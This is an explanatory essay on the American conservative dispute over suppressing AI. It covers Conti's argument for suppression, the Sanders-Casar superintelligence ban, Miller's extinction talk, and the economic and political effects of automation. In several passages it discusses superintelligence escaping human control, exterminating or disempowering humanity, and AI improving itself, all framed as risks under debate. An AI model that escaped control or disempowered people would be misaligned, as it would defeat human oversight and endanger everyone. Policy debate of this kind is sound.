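# Conservative arguments for suppressing powerful AI, and the innovation-first reply

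## What the dispute is about and who takes part

American conservatives disagree about whether to suppress artificial intelligence (AI), whose possible harms are severe and hard to reverse. One side argues that conservatives are wary of sudden change and so should stop AI, or at least hold it back. The other argues that they should speed it up because it promises economic growth, national strength and greater freedom. Each side calls its position the conservative one. The clearest argument for holding AI back is *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, a July 2026 essay in Compact by Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton University.

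Suppression means stopping the development or wide use of a technology through a ban, a moratorium (a temporary legal halt) or strict limits. Permitting a technology under rules is not suppression. Suppression is the strongest form of restraint, a family of positions that would slow or limit AI. Accelerationism is the opposite view, that people should develop and adopt AI as fast as possible. Innovation-first conservatism overlaps with accelerationism but is based more on a rule about government than on a wish for speed. Its supporters would let new technology proceed by default and correct harms once someone has proved them.

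AI has changed a great deal since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought it to a mass public. ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, software that learns from very large amounts of human work and then produces its own text, images or sound. As of December 2026, the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier AI, also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Conti wrote in July that AI was already outpacing humans in many areas of research. On September 3 OpenAI released a new model, Astra. Days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another leading developer, because he believed that its work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's head of alignment research, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of a species-ending catastrophe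 above 10 percent, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

### From a permanent ban to acceleration

A permanent ban is at one end of the range of positions on AI, and the fullest draft of one comes from the left. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to outlaw superintelligence, the usual name for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would set a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for people who try to get around the prohibition and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing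 penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Conti, on the right, also wants to end the pursuit of superintelligence but drafts no statute.

A pause, unlike a ban, has a condition that ends it. The same bill contains both. A statement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a temporary halt to advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Amodei's proposal is milder than a pause. He asks developers to improve their models more slowly, partly by voluntary agreement and partly under government regulation.

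Some proposals would limit particular uses of AI. Conti would keep AI that competes with human authors and artists from spreading through civil society. Other conservatives would restrict minors' access to chatbots. These limits leave other uses legal, so a person can support them and still want AI in hospitals or the armed forces.

Many conservative critics of the industry favor rules that would let development continue. More than 60 allies of President Donald Trump urged him in 2026 to require testing and approval of powerful models before release, according to The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism*, an essay that rejects both "uncritical acceleration and reactionary panic." Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has worked on legislation with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*,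 reported in September that the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. In March, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, joined progressives, labor unions and faith groups in a declaration of 34 principles. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power among the declaration's themes, and the signers also affirmed that AI has "incredible opportunities" to help people. Rules can amount to a pause if a regulator must approve every model and sets a test that none can pass.

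Those at the far end of the dispute want to accelerate AI. The Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit, says in its manifesto that it exists to oppose "the escalating panic around AI" and blames decades of stagnation for the country's worst problems. But the group does not oppose every rule. In *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI*, it praised Trump's framework as an effort to protect the public from real harms rather than speculative ones. Trump went further in September 2026, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president and called AI risk a "HOAX."

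### Superintelligence, chatbots and data centers

A person's place on this scale can depend on what they are asked about. Writers and politicians often conflate three targets, and a measure aimed at one may do little about the others.

Superintelligence does not yet exist. Roll Call describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that would equal human reasoning, and superintelligence as one that would surpass AGI. Conti quotes the developers' own standard for AGI, a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly than is common. They include any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban based on that definition would also cover much of what developers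 call AGI. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call AI in general "superintelligence," because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. Conservatives who say America must win superintelligence and those who say America must ban it may therefore mean different systems.

Another set of objections concerns the chatbots already in use, which would stay on sale even if superintelligence were outlawed. Conti calls them anthropomorphic AI, meaning models that imitate human personality, emotion and patterns of thought. He argues that they are already changing how people think, write and relate to one another, and that most critics overlook this because they look only at future dangers. When a new conservative coalition launched in March 2026, it released a video of congressional testimony from parents who say that chatbots harmed their children, some of whom died by suicide.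 Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) presents that testimony as a reason for safeguards.

Data centers are buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Opponents object to their use of land, water and electricity, to their noise, and to the private deals that bring them to a town. One proposed project, Stratos in Box Elder County, Utah, would spread data centers and energy development over about 40,000 acres. In November 2026, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, Hawley urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority, and his plans included a moratorium on data centers. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) defines a moratorium as a temporary legal pause on building, approving or expanding them.

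Other Republican proposals on data centers are narrower. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would support local moratoriums. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio proposed that technology companies pay for the power generation and infrastructure their sites need, and Trump said he would have signed that bill. Hawley's earlier bill with Blumenthal, introduced in February, would have required data centers to bring their own power source and disclose how much electricity they use. Matt Hasan, an economist interviewed by Newsweek, warned against confusing "a coalition demanding accountability" with one ready to stop construction nationwide.

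A halt to new data centers could slow the training of larger models, but it would not shut down chatbots that are already running. Opponents of AI also don't need to oppose data centers. Conti dismisses the claim that AI consumes too many resources as "empirically overblown," and thinks such arguments make it easy for the industry to portray its critics as enemies of growth.

The targets merged in a public debate in Dallas on September 9, 2026, between Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's podcast, and Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the defense software company Palantir. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that Allen called the data center an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" that had broken out and invaded other companies. He also spoke of children "deranged" by technology and of schools falling into the hands of tech firms. His criticisms covered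 runaway agents, children's products and data centers, which call for quite different laws. Lonsdale replied by comparing AI to railroads and jet aircraft, placing it in an American tradition of growth through new machines.

Some activists deliberately link AI and data centers. In *AI Factions*, Gage describes a group on the left, the AI Populists, who see a data center moratorium as leverage because slowing construction creates room for demands about who controls AI. An NBC exit poll in November also treated "AI and data centers" as one issue, so its results don't distinguish voters who dislike chatbots from those who dislike a nearby data center.

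### The camps on the right

In *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (August 2026), Luke Nicastro sorts the American right into three camps. One of them, the Skeptics, comes mainly from the religious and populist right and sees more danger than opportunity in fast AI development. Skeptics worry about displaced workers, the power of a small, unaccountable elite, and what AI does to families and local communities. They include Hawley and two governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. Nicastro finds their proposals sometimes vague, especially on jobs, where the possible remedies are awkward for Republicans.

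The techno-optimists want AI to advance quickly. They include David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the policy analyst Dean Ball. Nicastro uses the term "moderates" for those between the techno-optimists and the Skeptics, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and most elected Republicans. He thinks techno-optimists hold the strongest positions in the administration, although some of the people he spoke to thought Sacks's departure had left a gap. He also thinks sustained hostility from voters could push moderates toward the Skeptics. He offers the scheme only as a useful heuristic, and notes that people friendly to AI disagree among themselves, as the China hawks at the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute do with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

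These camps draw on older traditions. Social conservatives judge a policy by its effect on family, faith and moral character. Populists side with ordinary workers and towns against large companies and distant elites. Libertarians want a small state and free markets, and distrust any official power to license inventions. The Tech Right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with the Republican Party who favor rapid AI development and light regulation. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), its members believe that AI brings abundance and that regulation protects established firms and helps China.

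Social conservatives and the Tech Right were recently partners. Both had hopes for the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's 2025 project to shrink the federal bureaucracy with the help of technologists. By September 2025, WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* described a "gaping chasm" between them, and in June 2026 The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* declared the partnership over. An essay in City Journal places the quarrel within an American argument between liberty and order that goes back to Jefferson and Hamilton. But conservative thinking about AI policy was "virtually non-existent" until quite recently, says Brad Littlejohn, who advises the Alliance for a Better Future, in *Fighting for a Better Future*.

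The labels are still uncertain. Gage lists Littlejohn's group, the Alliance for a Better Future, as a pro-AI ally of the Tech Right's campaign network, while Nicastro calls it socially conservative. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) names the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among its members and quotes its chief executive, Janet Kelly, attacking companies that seek "regulatory and legal amnesty." Nicastro's description fits that membership better, though the group also calls itself pro-innovation. People also use the same words to mean different things. Gage observes that "safety" can refer to human extinction or to the protection of children, and many on the Tech Right take it to mean a plan by big firms to write rules that suit themselves.

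### Preemption, precaution and permission

Preemption occurs when a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. If a state requires AI companies to report accidents and Congress then passes a preemptive law without that requirement, the companies no longer have to report. Supporters such as the Alliance for the Future want a single national policy instead of "fifty distinct and contradictory ones." Preemption need not favor industry, since a federal law could be stricter than the state laws it replaces, but in practice the Tech Right has pushed for it and populists in both parties have opposed it.

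The precautionary principle is the rule that a possible grave harm justifies limits before anyone has proved the harm. Permissionless innovation is the rule that people may try new technologies without prior approval unless someone shows serious harm. The two differ over who must supply the evidence. For example, a company that wants to sell a talking companion for small children would have to show that it is safe before the first sale under the precautionary principle. Under permissionless innovation, the company could sell it at once, and a regulator or an injured family would have to show that it does damage.

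Option value is what people gain by delaying an irreversible decision until they know more. A government that waits a year before allowing a new kind of AI can still allow it later, but it may be unable to recall a model that millions of people have copied. Waiting also means losing whatever good the model would have done in that year.

How much weight these rules deserve depends partly on whether AI is a special case. In September 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, co-hosted a meeting of the G20 group of large economies at which all members endorsed principles advising against new regulators just for AI. Forkast quotes him as saying that policymakers should not treat each emerging technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem." Conti bases his whole case on the belief that AI is such a problem.

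## The argument from caution and distrust of regulators

Conti's belief that AI is a special case is one step in a longer argument. His essay in Compact does not number the steps, but they come to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Conservatives value the society they already have and regard sudden change as a loss.
2. AI differs in kind from earlier inventions.
3. Nobody can say how bad its effects might be. Conti calls its downsides "unfathomable."
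4. Conservatives do not trust regulators to be effective or impartial, so they cannot count on officials to install working safeguards later.
5. The conservative response to AI is therefore "suppression, not encouragement."

On its own, the third premise would count against almost any invention, because a worried person can imagine nearly anything leading to limitless disaster. Conti avoids this by confining his argument to AI. He does not want conservatives to oppose AI out of dislike for billionaires, capitalism or new technology in general.

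An obvious reply to the third premise is that if nobody can put a limit on AI's harms, nobody can put a limit on its benefits either. Conti answers with the first premise. People who are content with their country have little reason to gamble it, however large the prize, and he thinks anyone who would take that bet "is not a conservative." The fourth premise rules out the option many cautious people would choose, which is to let AI develop and regulate it as problems appear.

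### What earlier conservatives wrote about change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conservatism in the broad sense as an instinctive fear of sudden change. Conti takes his version from Edmund Burke, Walter Bagehot and Samuel Huntington. Michael Oakeshott and Russell Kirk wrote more directly about innovation and progress.

Conti quotes *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), in which Burke, a member of the British Parliament who opposed the Revolution, warns that if people remake the state with every fashion, the generations will lose their connection and men will become like "the flies of a summer." Burke goes on to imagine a teacher who finishes training a pupil and finds "every thing altered," so that the training earns only contempt. This fits Conti's worry even better, since Conti describes young people today who cannot tell whether their preparation will matter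 and older people who have no useful advice for them. But Burke was attacking people who set out to remake a constitution, whereas private companies develop AI, and it spreads largely because customers choose to use it.

Burke also defended change. He thought that a state without "the means of some change" could not preserve itself, and that reformers should repair only the faulty part. He came closest to suppression when he wrote about French revolutionary ideas. In the extracts published as Burke's *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, he argues that if the French remedy is a panacea, Britain does not want it, and if it is a plague, Britain needs "the most severe quarantine." Conti treats AI in much the same way and also rejects the promised cure. But a quarantine keeps out something foreign, and American companies build AI at home. In the same extracts, Burke observes that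 a measure that does harm at first may turn out well, and that a pleasing start may end badly. A conservative who took this seriously would distrust the developers' promises but would also hesitate to condemn AI on less than four years of experience with chatbots.

Bagehot, a Victorian journalist, supports less of the argument. His line that "the essence of Toryism is enjoyment" comes from an essay on the historian Thomas Macaulay in *Literary Studies, volume 2*. He was describing the Cavaliers, the royalists of the English Civil War, and arguing that people keep old customs alive by enjoying them. That fits Conti's claim that conservatives are happy with what they have, but it does not show that they are cautious. Bagehot's Cavaliers are impulsive, and he says of them that "a rich daring loves danger." The passage does not discuss technology or what a government should forbid.

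In *Conservatism as an Ideology*, the Harvard political scientist Huntington (1957) read Burke as a defender of established institutions rather than a spokesman for aristocracy or a teacher of universal values. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard (1957), in *Huntington on Conservatism*, summarized Huntington's view of conservatism as the defense of any existing institutions against fundamental challenge. Conti cites Huntington for the idea that conservatives speak for people who are "fundamentally happy" with the social order. Another passage, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Huntington, the woke, and Radicalization* (2023), would support Conti's argument better. In it Huntington argues that liberal institutions may need conservatives to defend them, and that the conservative's true enemy is "the extreme radical." On this view, a conservative can defend American liberal democracy against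 AI developers who hope to transform human life.

Huntington's theory that conservatism defends whatever institutions exist does not settle whether conservatives should oppose AI. Existing American institutions include free enterprise and a software industry that needs few permits. If AI became an established part of national life, the theory would give conservatives a reason to defend it. Opponents therefore have a reason to act early, but the theory gives them no reason to prefer a ban to other forms of protection.

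The English philosopher Oakeshott's 1956 essay "On Being Conservative" describes a disposition to prefer the familiar to the unknown and "present laughter to utopian bliss." *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd* (Pollack, 2009) reproduces his conclusions about innovation. Oakeshott holds that because the loss from change is certain and the gain only possible, the person proposing a change must show that it will do good on the whole. Conservatives, in his account, prefer changes that grow out of the existing situation, and remedies for specific defects over schemes to improve human life in general. They want change to proceed slowly, with pauses to observe the consequences and adjust, and to happen when its effects are most likely to stay within what people intended.

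The race to build superintelligence fails almost all of these tests. But someone who applied them would ask for small, slow innovations, and Oakeshott never asks for innovation to stop. He also believed that every innovation brings more change than its designers planned and that nobody can foresee all of it. If he was right, Conti must show that the possible consequences of AI are far worse than those of other inventions, not just that they are unknown.

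Oakeshott limited the argument in two further ways. In Gauthier's excerpts, *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, he writes that the conservative disposition is strongest in people who have much to enjoy and may lose it, and weak or absent when "the present is arid." A patient with an incurable disease may reasonably be less attached to the present than a tenured professor. He also distinguished private caution from public law. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022) quotes him describing governing as "a specific and limited activity," which provides rules to prevent conflicts between people and redress for those whom others injure. Someone who intensely dislikes an innovation therefore still needs a further reason for the state to forbid it.

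In *Ten Conservative Principles*, Kirk says that conservatives prefer the devil they know, and he quotes the congressman John Randolph: "Providence moves slowly, but the devil always hurries." An article in Compact uses the same saying about the known devil to present Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence as a conservative idea, with AI as the devil nobody knows. But Kirk opposed only what he called the cult of Progress, the belief that new things are always better. He favored "reasoned and temperate progress" and wanted nothing in a society to be wholly old or wholly new. He thought a complex society could not have simple remedies that worked, and he compared sudden reforms to slashing surgery. A nationwide ban on products that people already use for school and work could be such a reform.

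None of these five writers recommends permanently prohibiting an invention. Conti goes further than they do because he doubts that AI can arrive gradually. He writes that a home keeps its identity if its owners add a wing, replace the roof and renovate the kitchen over several decades, but it cannot survive burning down overnight. If companies could introduce AI gradually, the tradition he cites would favor letting them do so.

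### Is AI a normal technology?

Conti gives several reasons for treating AI as unique. Earlier machines made some material process more efficient in a limited area, while developers expect AI to surpass all humans at creative and intellectual work. AI also uses language, which he considers the distinguishing mark of human beings. People had decades of trial and error during the industrial revolution, but AI is advancing within a few years. Finally, the industry's own leaders do not think they are building an ordinary product, and he argues that anyone who calls AI a "normal technology" must assume these leaders are deluded about their own work.

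The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularized that phrase in 2025. People who hold the view can accept that AI will matter as much as electricity did, but they expect laws, habits and organizations to set the pace of its spread, leaving time to correct mistakes. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argued that extreme dangers would not be sudden and that people would see them coming in time to change course. Conti, however, thinks it unlikely that anyone could slow or stop AI at the critical moment.

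Rapid progress in the laboratory does not decide between them, because hospitals and courts may take years to change how they work even after a capable model is available. But adoption can be very fast when individuals do not need an institution's permission. Conti's best example is the student essay. He writes that within four years of ChatGPT's release, cheating had made it pointless to assign papers. Universities had no chance to decide whether they wanted this change, and a warning would have helped little unless someone could act on it.

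The testimony of AI executives is weaker evidence. They know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how a society will respond. Conti himself mentions the suspicion that they boasted of apocalyptic powers to raise capital. Still, a company that warns of extinction also invites regulation, so salesmanship doesn't fully explain the warnings.

Conti uses history inconsistently. He says that successful adaptation to railroads, factories and telephones gives no reason for confidence about AI. Yet he predicts that people will have to use AI whether they like it or not, citing the smartphone, which few working Americans can now do without. If the smartphone is evidence about AI, so are the earlier cases in which societies adapted. Conti can still make the more modest claim that AI affects more kinds of activity than most earlier inventions and is developing faster. Those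 differences may justify unusual caution, but they do not make past experience useless.

People can call a technology normal and still want it regulated. Governments license medicines and inspect aircraft, which are both normal technologies. Conti assumes that people who use the phrase want a hands-off policy, but the essay that reported Brooks's view called for "critical guardrails" and warned that talk of the apocalypse would distract people from building them.

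Conti's third premise, about unfathomable harms, also applies to only part of what he wants to suppress. He says it is impossible to know what will happen, but also that "we can be confident" that widespread AI will make society less free and people less virtuous. These statements are compatible because he is uncertain about superintelligence and confident about chatbots. An argument from unlimited possible harm may therefore support ending the pursuit of superintelligence, but to justify keeping chatbots out of civil society, Conti needs evidence of the damage they do.

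### Can people who distrust regulators support a ban?

Conti writes that modern American conservatives take the perversity of government regulation as an axiom. Social conservatives also expect public services and regulations to drift to the left eventually. He argues that people who believe this cannot consistently let AI advance and hope that a future government will build good guardrails, a hope he calls "technocratic hubris."

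But the state would also have to enforce a ban. Officials would need to define the forbidden systems, then find and punish the people building them. To stop superintelligence, they would probably have to monitor large data centers and inspect what companies train there.

A ban on chatbots would be harder to enforce. Conti laments that he will never again know for sure whether a human wrote the text in front of him. Officials would not know either, so they could not enforce a ban on AI writing by reading what people publish. They could act against companies that sell access to models, but to stop people who had copied a model onto their own computers, they would have to inspect those computers. Conti fears that AI will let the powerful track speakers and end anonymity, and a thorough ban on private use could require some of the same surveillance.

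A defender of suppression can reply that a simple prohibition leaves officials less discretion than case-by-case rules. Under a licensing system, a regulator must decide whether each model is safe enough, often using evidence from a company that understands the model better. The company can lobby over every decision, and political appointees can favor their friends. If a law instead forbids anyone to train a model with more than a stated amount of computing power, the official only has to check that amount, a court can review the official's finding, and the company has little to negotiate about.

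This reply is fairly strong for frontier AI. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they need big, visible facilities to do it. Even so, someone must set the computing threshold and lower it as developers learn to achieve more with less computing.

The reply is much weaker for anthropomorphic AI. Whether a program imitates a personality or competes with human authors is a matter of degree. Conti grants that machine translation will open many new texts to experienced readers. A law that permitted translation but restricted AI writing would need a boundary between them, and someone would have to rule on doubtful cases. Exceptions for medicine or disabled users would need boundaries too. Each exception would give officials back some of the discretion that the ban was supposed to remove.

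The government would also be tempted to exempt itself from a ban. The American Conservative recounts that the Trump administration defended its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk while it explored using the company's Mythos model against cyber threats. Officials who might enforce a ban have their own reasons for wanting the technology. If they stopped civilians from using advanced AI and kept it for themselves, people who distrust the state would be worse off. Kirk warned that when revolutionaries abolish old restraints, power "always finds its way into someone's hands," and his warning also applies to a ban on AI.

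The strength of Conti's premise also depends on why someone distrusts regulators. If officials are incompetent, a conservative may prefer a ban, because even a badly run ban stops some dangerous work that badly run safeguards would let through. The ban would also forfeit AI's benefits, which Conti rates low. If officials are biased, a ban is more dangerous, because it gives them criminal penalties to use against people they dislike. Clear rules reduce that danger but cannot stop officials from choosing whom to prosecute.

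Some of Conti's own examples count against the premise. He says Americans are right to keep child labor laws and environmental standards, even though repealing them would increase output. Governments wrote those rules after industry had spread, and officials enforce them. He also describes as "salutary signs" several current proposals that rely on the judgment of officials, including Senator Marsha Blackburn's plan for regulations to protect children and creators, and the Trump administration's moves to halt the distribution of models it considered a threat to national security.

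Conti could answer that governments have less time to control AI than they had to control factories. This is a better argument than a general distrust of government because it explains why a state that eventually controlled child labor might still fail to control AI. But it depends on his claim about the speed of change, and it would not apply to a technology that governments had already slowed down.

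The fourth premise counts against releasing AI first and regulating it later, but it also leaves out the option of a law that applies the precautionary principle before each new model's release. Such a law would put Oakeshott's burden of proof into practice. Regulators would still have to judge the proof, and companies would still lobby them, but if the regulators did nothing, the model would not be released. Conti's premises support this arrangement at least as well as they support a permanent ban.

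### Geoffrey Miller's argument from extinction

Ten months before Conti's essay appeared, psychology professor Geoffrey Miller argued for suppression, relying far less on conservative ideas about change. He spoke in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, a Washington gathering of the nationalist right with about 1,200 registered attendees, many of them Trump administration staff. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) contains the full text.

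Miller begins with how companies make AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and can read and debug it, but they make a modern AI model by training a network on more than 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The trained network has over a trillion numerical settings, which Miller says would take a person about 130,000 years to read aloud. Nobody understands how these settings produce the model's behavior, so nobody knows how to make the model serve human interests. The companies still intend to build superintelligence, and Miller concludes that it could exterminate humanity.

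Miller reports that most experts on AI safety put the chance of this at 20 percent or more, and he puts it well over 50 percent. He compares building superintelligence to Russian roulette in which people disagree only about whether the revolver holds one round or five, a range of roughly 17 to 83 percent. These figures are personal judgments, and people who fear a catastrophe are more likely to work in AI safety, which probably raises the average among specialists. But Miller's argument does not require a figure as high as his own, because most people would refuse a far smaller chance of human extinction if they believed it was real.

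Miller's argument doesn't require anyone to be content with American society, because a radical has as much reason to avoid extinction as a conservative does. He also doesn't rely on distrust of regulators. He wants governments to shut down all work on superintelligence worldwide through strict, aggressively enforced regulations and treaties. He would allow narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and he advises Keeper, a company that uses it for matchmaking. His proposal therefore doesn't cover the chatbots that Conti objects to.

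Miller also wants people to stigmatize AI developers as "betrayers of our species." In a comment below the published text, he argues that laws and treaties will not be enough and that moral stigma is the public's main source of power. People can apply stigma without government inspectors, which should appeal to those who distrust the state. Stigma is less likely to work on developers whose colleagues and friends admire their work.

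Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, objected that Miller had attacked the rationalists in his talk despite saying he wanted to build a coalition. That community includes many of the people who have worked longest on AI risk, and Sotala expected conservatives who liked the talk to discount those people's expertise. Miller replied that technical safety research often helps AI companies look responsible while they continue as before.

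Miller spends only a small part of the talk on extinction because, he explains, audiences often find the risk too speculative or distant. He spends most of it on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion even if people survived. In an online discussion, *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, he says he emphasized work and marriage because those subjects get conservatives' attention, and that with liberals he would talk about inequality instead.

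### Caution without suppression

Other conservatives accept much of this caution but still reject a ban. In June 2025, Compact published one of the earlier examples of this position, *Conservatives Must Resist AI Accelerationism*, by Owen Yingling, a student at the University of Chicago. The month before, the House of Representatives had voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. Yingling thought the measure contradicted both Kirk's warning about the cult of Progress and Oakeshott's preference for present laughter. By his estimate, models were doubling in scale about every nine months, so by 2035 the states might face systems a thousand times more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and have no authority over them.

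Yingling's modest remedy was to let the moratorium expire after two years, so that Congress would have to return to the subject and keep up with the technology. Conti, by contrast, expects later regulation to fail. Yingling pointed to earlier Republican support for targeted rules. A Republican Congress passed a law protecting the online data of children under 13. President George W. Bush signed a law in 2008 against genetic discrimination in jobs and insurance, and Trump signed one in 2018 that let the government block more foreign investments in critical technologies. These laws show that conservatives don't always treat regulation as perverse. But Yingling does not examine how well the laws worked, and Conti's premise is about whether regulation works.

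The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* comes closer to Conti. The magazine belongs to the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. The essay compares the problem of controlling AI to original sin, because flawed people may build machines that inherit their flaws and pursue bad goals with superhuman ability. It recommends "stewardship," which it distinguishes from both utopian enthusiasm and Luddite rejection. Under this approach, states would experiment with their own policies, while the federal government and international bodies would handle threats to human survival. America would lead in AI and build its own values into the technology. The essay also borrows Burke's idea of a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn to suggest that people might choose not to build some capabilities, especially any that could escape human control.

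That last condition could bring stewardship close to suppression. If superintelligence cannot be controlled, a steward would refuse to build it, just as Conti would. The essay's position on timing also matches his, since it argues that the only guardrails will be those people build before AI starts to improve itself. But it does not explain who would decide that a capability was too dangerous, or how America could stay ahead of China without building it.

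The American Conservative calls its position "AI realism" and tells the right to stop asking whether AI can be stopped. It argues that retreat would hand the future to rivals who care less about liberty. It wants to keep accountable officials in charge of decisions that affect a person's freedom or livelihood, let outsiders audit any AI that exercises public power, and respect the consent of towns that host data centers. It also wants government agencies to remain able to replace one company's model with another's. In *AI is coming for your job, your voice, and your worldview*, Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly calls for political limits that protect liberty and transparency, and says he is not asking for a ban.

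The realists share Conti's suspicion of officials. They want no new "priesthood of regulators," but they don't believe markets alone can preserve a republic. Several of their proposals don't need a large regulator. An agency can require audit rights in its contract with an AI company, and a county can refuse a building permit. These powers would not reach a company that trains a dangerous model for private customers in a place that welcomes data centers. That case would require some kind of national authority, and the realists have not described one they would trust.

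## The argument that safe AI would still destroy what conservatives value

If engineers learned to keep superintelligence under human control, Miller's argument from extinction would lose its force, but most of Conti's objections would remain. Conti doubts that anyone can guarantee safety. He also argues that even AI that stayed under control would end the American way of life, because it threatens capitalism, the work ethic, personal responsibility, individual freedom and common-sense morality. In his claims about capitalism and self-government, he assumes that AI will eventually do nearly all human work. His claims about judgment and free choice are less speculative, because they start from the chatbots and smartphones people already use.

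### Capitalism without work

Conti defines capitalism mainly by its labor market, in which most people live by selling their work at a market price. If AI did nearly everything better and more cheaply, few people could earn a living this way, and the government would have to support the rest. Elon Musk has predicted a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Others suggest that the government guarantee everyone a job, a promise that Conti traces to the socialists of 1848. Conti writes in Compact that the end of market wages as the main source of income would be "the death knell of capitalism."

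Conti supports this with older writers on why private property exists. The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke justified property by the work people must do because the earth does not meet their needs without it. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that property rules were useful only because goods were scarce. If everyone had a "profuse abundance" of everything, nobody would need to divide it up. In the late 1850s, Karl Marx predicted that as industry advanced, wealth would depend less on hours of labor and more on science and machinery, until workers merely watched over production. An economy based on exchanging the products of labor would then break down. Conti concludes that America's loudest anti-communists might prove Marx right.

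However, an economy could lose its labor market and keep private property, in which case it would not be communist. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes an economy in which companies go on trading with each other after AI has replaced their workers. Land, energy, computing power and robots keep their value, and landlords and energy companies earn more than ever. Cafe chains and marketing firms disappear because their customers no longer have incomes. Drago and Laine consider this a disaster for ordinary people.

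Their account also weakens Conti's use of Hume, who was imagining an abundance of everything, because AI would not create more land. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, examines how people could lose influence without an AI rebellion. It suggests that entertainment might become plentiful while goods that need a lot of physical resources become more expensive. Some necessities could become unaffordable, and people would then need property rules as much as ever. The paper also includes a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them, so a few years of rising pay would not prove Conti wrong.

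Conti's remaining argument is that if nothing people do affects what they receive, the economy becomes "a mere game of entitlements and incumbency." He notes that Adam Smith, Montesquieu and other early defenders of commerce believed it made people honest, reliable and independent, and says they would not have accepted wealth as compensation for worse character. Someone who lives on dividends from an AI company needs none of those virtues. But some people already live on inherited shares, and conservatives do not usually say that these people have left capitalism.

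Conti's alternative is a "property-owning democracy," in which policy spreads property as widely as possible and rewards people who save and invest. This would also work in an automated economy, because if most families owned part of the machines, they could live on the returns without a government check. Conti would still object to a life without work, even in a capitalist economy, because he thinks human beings exist to produce and achieve rather than merely to consume.

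### A state that does not need its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how states came to rely on citizens for labor, taxes and military service, and how this reliance made states more responsive to them. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Tax collection also depends on most people paying without being forced. Conti fears that AI will remove these reasons. He expects citizens to become subjects if robots fight the wars and AI companies supply the revenue.

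He compares such a country to an oil state. The resource curse is the theory that plentiful oil or minerals can keep a country from becoming democratic, because a ruler with that income does not need to tax productive citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. Drago and Laine extend the comparison to AI. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country, most of which are rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If other governments came to depend on AI companies to a similar degree, Drago and Laine would see this as a sign that the curse had begun. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, and oil eventually runs out.

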